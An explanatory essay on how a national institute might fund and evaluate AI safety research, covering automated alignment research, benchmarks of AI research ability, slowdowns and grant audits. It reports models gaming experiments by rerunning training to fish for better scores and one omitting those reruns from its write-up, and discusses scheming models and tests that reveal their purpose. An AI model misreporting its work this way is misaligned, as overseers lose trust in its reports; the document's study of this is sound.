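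Keeping some money in reserve lets an institute respond to events, for instance by repeating an important experiment when a new model comes out. But holding back a tenth of the £27 million would have meant six fewer projects in the first round. A finance ministry may also see unspent money as a sign that the institute doesn't need it.

Staged payments let a funder try more projects and keep funding the best. The same £27 million could pay for the first six months of 80 projects and the second six months of 40. But half the teams would lose their funding just as they were getting started, and good researchers with other options might not apply. Teams would also have a reason to choose work that looks good after six months, which would discourage theoretical work.

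Finally, an institute can decide in advance when to review its agenda. Reviews on fixed dates are easy to plan, but at the current rate the time horizon would more than triple between reviews six months apart. Reviews triggered by a capability level would come sooner if progress sped up. However, people can disagree about whether AI has reached that level. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress, which requires progress at about twice the earlier rate. Cotra reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already has.

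An institute could also use a broader measure than the time horizon. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are rough judgements, but a jump in several at once would be a good reason to review the agenda. The UK institute has shown interest in such measures by funding Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which collected researchers' views on how to evaluate the relevant abilities.

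It seems best to review the agenda every six months, or earlier if AI reaches an agreed level of capability. For each project, the reviewers could ask whether they would fund it today and whether a model could now do the work. If each review took three days for each of 60 teams, two reviews a year would take 360 working days. That is a modest amount of time for a £27 million fund, provided the reviewers have the power to stop projects.

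### Resolution's case for automating theory

AI could outpace safety research, but it may also speed it up. In automated safety research, AI systems do a large part of the work. Irving's non-profit, Resolution, is relying heavily on this approach.

In mid-2026, Resolution argued that such research had become possible for two reasons. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so they could run experiments, and frontier models had begun to produce new mathematics, such as a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Its founders think automation will work best if it combines theory with experiments.

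Part of the argument is that computers can check formal proofs. Companies can therefore train models to write proofs by rewarding correct ones, and researchers can easily reject incorrect ones. Irving thinks this could make theory easier to automate than experimental work, whose results often need interpretation.

Theory and experiments can each catch false progress that the other misses. Suppose one in ten of an AI system's ideas is right, and a round of experiments passes 90 percent of the right ideas and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Only a third of the ideas that pass will be right. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 69 percent of the ideas that pass both will be right. But the theoretical check adds nothing if it passes the same wrong ideas as the experiments.

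Resolution doesn't expect to hand the whole process to AI soon. Its founders think the best human researchers are still better than AI at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They expect much of the early work to be mundane, such as getting a model from one company to check the work of a model from another. They also say they "are not confident that automation will work in time".

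### How good is AI at research?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments, using eight tasks in areas such as training language models and defending them against hostile prompts. The model being tested planned the experiments, and a second model wrote and ran the code, so that coding ability would affect the results less. Each attempt could use one high-end GPU for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert on each task.

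The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach a given score. An attempt cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

However, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. It is improving much more slowly than the speed at which models find good solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. This may reflect the tasks more than the models, because none of the human experts' submissions contained one either.

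The result most relevant to safety research comes from a smaller experiment, in which Jaffe and Sherburn stopped the models from seeing how their work on four tasks would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. This drop could be due to chance because there were only four tasks, and the experts had access to the scores. But alignment researchers usually have no reliable score for what they care about, such as whether a model is honest, so a test with a clear score may make AI look more useful to them than it is.

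In a harder test, the models had no research idea to start from. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15 percent when its method's slowness was taken into account. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

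Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Two newer models, which had probably seen the original paper in training, still didn't fully match its results.

The 15 percent comes from a comparison with one paper and could have been quite different with another. But other evidence also suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at producing a good study by itself. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project in which AI agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already studied in work they had not yet published. Those researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected them.

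Research organisations also need people, or AI, to do many smaller jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher set.

OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend about £4.3 million over 250 working days, and 14 would use up the UK institute's planned annual budget. Automation makes individual experiments cheaper, but an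 institute may still need far more money to do research at the scale companies do.

Few of these tests measure judgement about safety research itself. Anthropic has tried to measure it with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The benchmark is small, and the experts' favourite isn't always the better proposal.

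### Why mistakes may be hard to catch

One of the most detailed objections to automated safety research comes from the UK institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the AI systems involved aren't trying to deceive anyone. Irving and Pfau co-wrote the paper, so Resolution's founders knew these problems well when they chose to rely on automation.

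The argument concerns an assessment of whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. If the assessment is favourable, developers release the model and use it to help assess the one after. People would gradually hand over more of the research to the models, until their own role was like that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

Many questions in this research have no clear right answer, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they run safer tests and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour after release. Experts can be wrong together about such questions for a long time, as physicists were about the aether, a substance they thought carried light.

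Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes in safety research to be harder to find than people's. If developers train models on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Models may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. One example is giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. AI can also produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry.

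Even if every paper is sound, researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from them as a group. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report one test for it. An honest model always passes each test, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that makes any model pass, the chance of scheming falls only to about one in six. Papers written by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

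In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes in research. In alignment, developers might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight might help by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing versions lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

This is a strong argument against trusting an AI-written safety assessment, but a weaker one against using AI in safety research at all. An institute can let AI write proofs that a computer checks, or code that people can test, while people decide what the results mean. This would lose some of the speed gained by using AI, and people would still need to judge whether a theorem describes real models.

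Checking could then become the main cost. An attempt like those in TasteVal costs $282, or about £210, while a day of a researcher's time costs about £1,000 on the figures used earlier. An institute could buy about 4,700 attempts for £1 million, but having a person spend a day checking each one would cost another £4.7 million. Given Owen and Bye's findings, skipping the checks would be unwise.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would show how well such checks work. In one, a team gets an AI model to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team found 90 percent of the errors, a funder would know that about one in ten similar errors would get through. In another, researchers would give an AI model the notes from partway through a research project whose outcome is already known, and compare its next steps with those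 people took. A national institute is well placed to fund this work because other funders and companies could use the results.

### Slowing AI development

Governments could try to slow AI down instead of speeding up safety research. If time horizons took twice as long to double, they would grow sixfold, not 37-fold, between the launch of a fund like The Alignment Project and the end of a one-year grant. A four-and-a-half-month pause would give researchers about as much time as cutting the fund's decision time to ten weeks, and it would help every safety researcher, not just the fund's grantees.

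Irving argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now, or earlier. One of his reasons is that developers notice and fix mistakes that make a model less capable, but a very capable model left misaligned by a mistake might do irreversible harm before they can correct it. So even if both kinds of mistake were equally common, capabilities would keep improving while the risk remained.

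Irving also thinks the safest training methods may be two to ten times slower than the alternatives. A company in a race can't easily accept that, but it might during a pause of a few months that applied to its competitors too. He would like governments to seek a longer slowdown by treaty, with inspections, and to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks, which any country can do alone.

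The most common objection to a slowdown is that some companies and countries would not comply, and those that did would fall behind. Irving accepts that a slowdown wouldn't affect everyone equally, but thinks persuading fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could be enough. That seems optimistic, because these people answer to investors, voters or colleagues who could replace them, and a treaty would have to outlast their time in office.

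Slowing down would also delay the benefits of better AI. Irving agrees that this is a real drawback, but he expects existing models to produce a lot of economic growth for years, because businesses have barely learned to use them. He is probably right about growth, but the delay could still harm a patient waiting for a new drug.

A third reply is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research, so a pause would be worth more once those models exist. Waiting is risky because nobody may recognise the last safe moment to pause. Irving expects people to be arguing about timelines even a week before a company trains a superintelligent model. Mowshowitz thinks such a model could arrive soon, and also stresses that companies could still choose to stop.

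A pause or slowdown in AI development is useful only if people spend the extra time on safety research. If companies spent a pause stockpiling chips and planning larger models, progress might jump when the pause ended. A national institute can't impose a pause, but it can prepare for one by keeping a list of urgent experiments, with teams and computing power ready to start. It could also use a slowdown to finish the longer theoretical projects that are hardest to justify when AI is advancing quickly.

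### Judging the results

Papers are the easiest results to count, but a funder would learn more from a few careful checks. For example, it could pay outside researchers to repeat the most important experiments and check the proofs behind any safety case. The correction to the debate theorem shows that such checks can be worthwhile even for work by leading specialists.

Use by other people is a better sign that research is useful. The UK institute's Inspect is free software for building and running tests of AI models, and METR switched to it from its own software when it revised its time-horizon tests in January 2026. METR had no obligation to switch, so this is good evidence that Inspect is useful. AgentHarm, which the institute developed with the security company Gray Swan, tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. If developers use it to find and fix weaknesses, that is evidence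 of its value, but a model's score alone doesn't show that the benchmark has made anyone safer. Foundational research may take much longer than testing tools like these to produce anything people can use.

Changes by AI developers matter most, because they affect the models that people use. Irving says that the UK institute has strengthened companies' safeguards. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, since companies often keep the details of their safeguards secret. The institute could help by recording each weakness it reports, when the company fixed it and whether the fix worked when retested, then publishing the totals. For foundational research, the equivalent would be a company changing how it trains its models. But a funder that judged research only by such changes would favour work close to existing products, which companies have the most reason to fund themselves.

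Some of the most valuable results identify obstacles. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The researchers repeatedly found and fixed flaws in the rules until they reached one they couldn't fix, the obfuscated arguments problem. An evaluation that counted only successes would have missed the value of this finding, which gave the UK institute one of its main questions for complexity theorists.

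Resolution plans to celebrate obstacles as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this. Some of their most famous results show that whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP, roughly the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. A similar result in alignment could save a funder from spending years on an approach that can't work, or give governments a reason to slow down. But an impossibility proof depends on its assumptions, so reviewers should check whether a small change to the method would get around it.

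### Did the funding make a difference?

Good results don't show that public money was necessary, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A successful applicant might otherwise have found another funder, done a smaller version of the project, or done other safety work that was just as useful. Some projects have several funders, each of which can claim credit for the result.

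For a rough comparison, the institute could ask the 41 shortlisted teams that The Alignment Project turned down what they did next. If ten of them went ahead with much the same project, that would suggest that about a quarter of the funded projects would have happened without the grant, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The comparison would be imperfect because the rejected proposals may have been weaker, and so less likely to attract other money, but it would still be better than asking successful applicants whether they needed their grants.

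There doesn't seem to be a published official audit or evaluation of the UK institute's research grants. It may be too soon for a full one, since many of the first projects are still running. But the projects will be easier to evaluate later if the institute records now, for example, what each team would otherwise have worked on and what it expected to find.

An auditor would also have to deal with secret results. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a partial model. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether important conclusions depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An audit of the UK institute on similar terms could protect details that would help an attacker, while showing Parliament how much of the institute's claimed success depends on evidence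 that only the auditor has seen.
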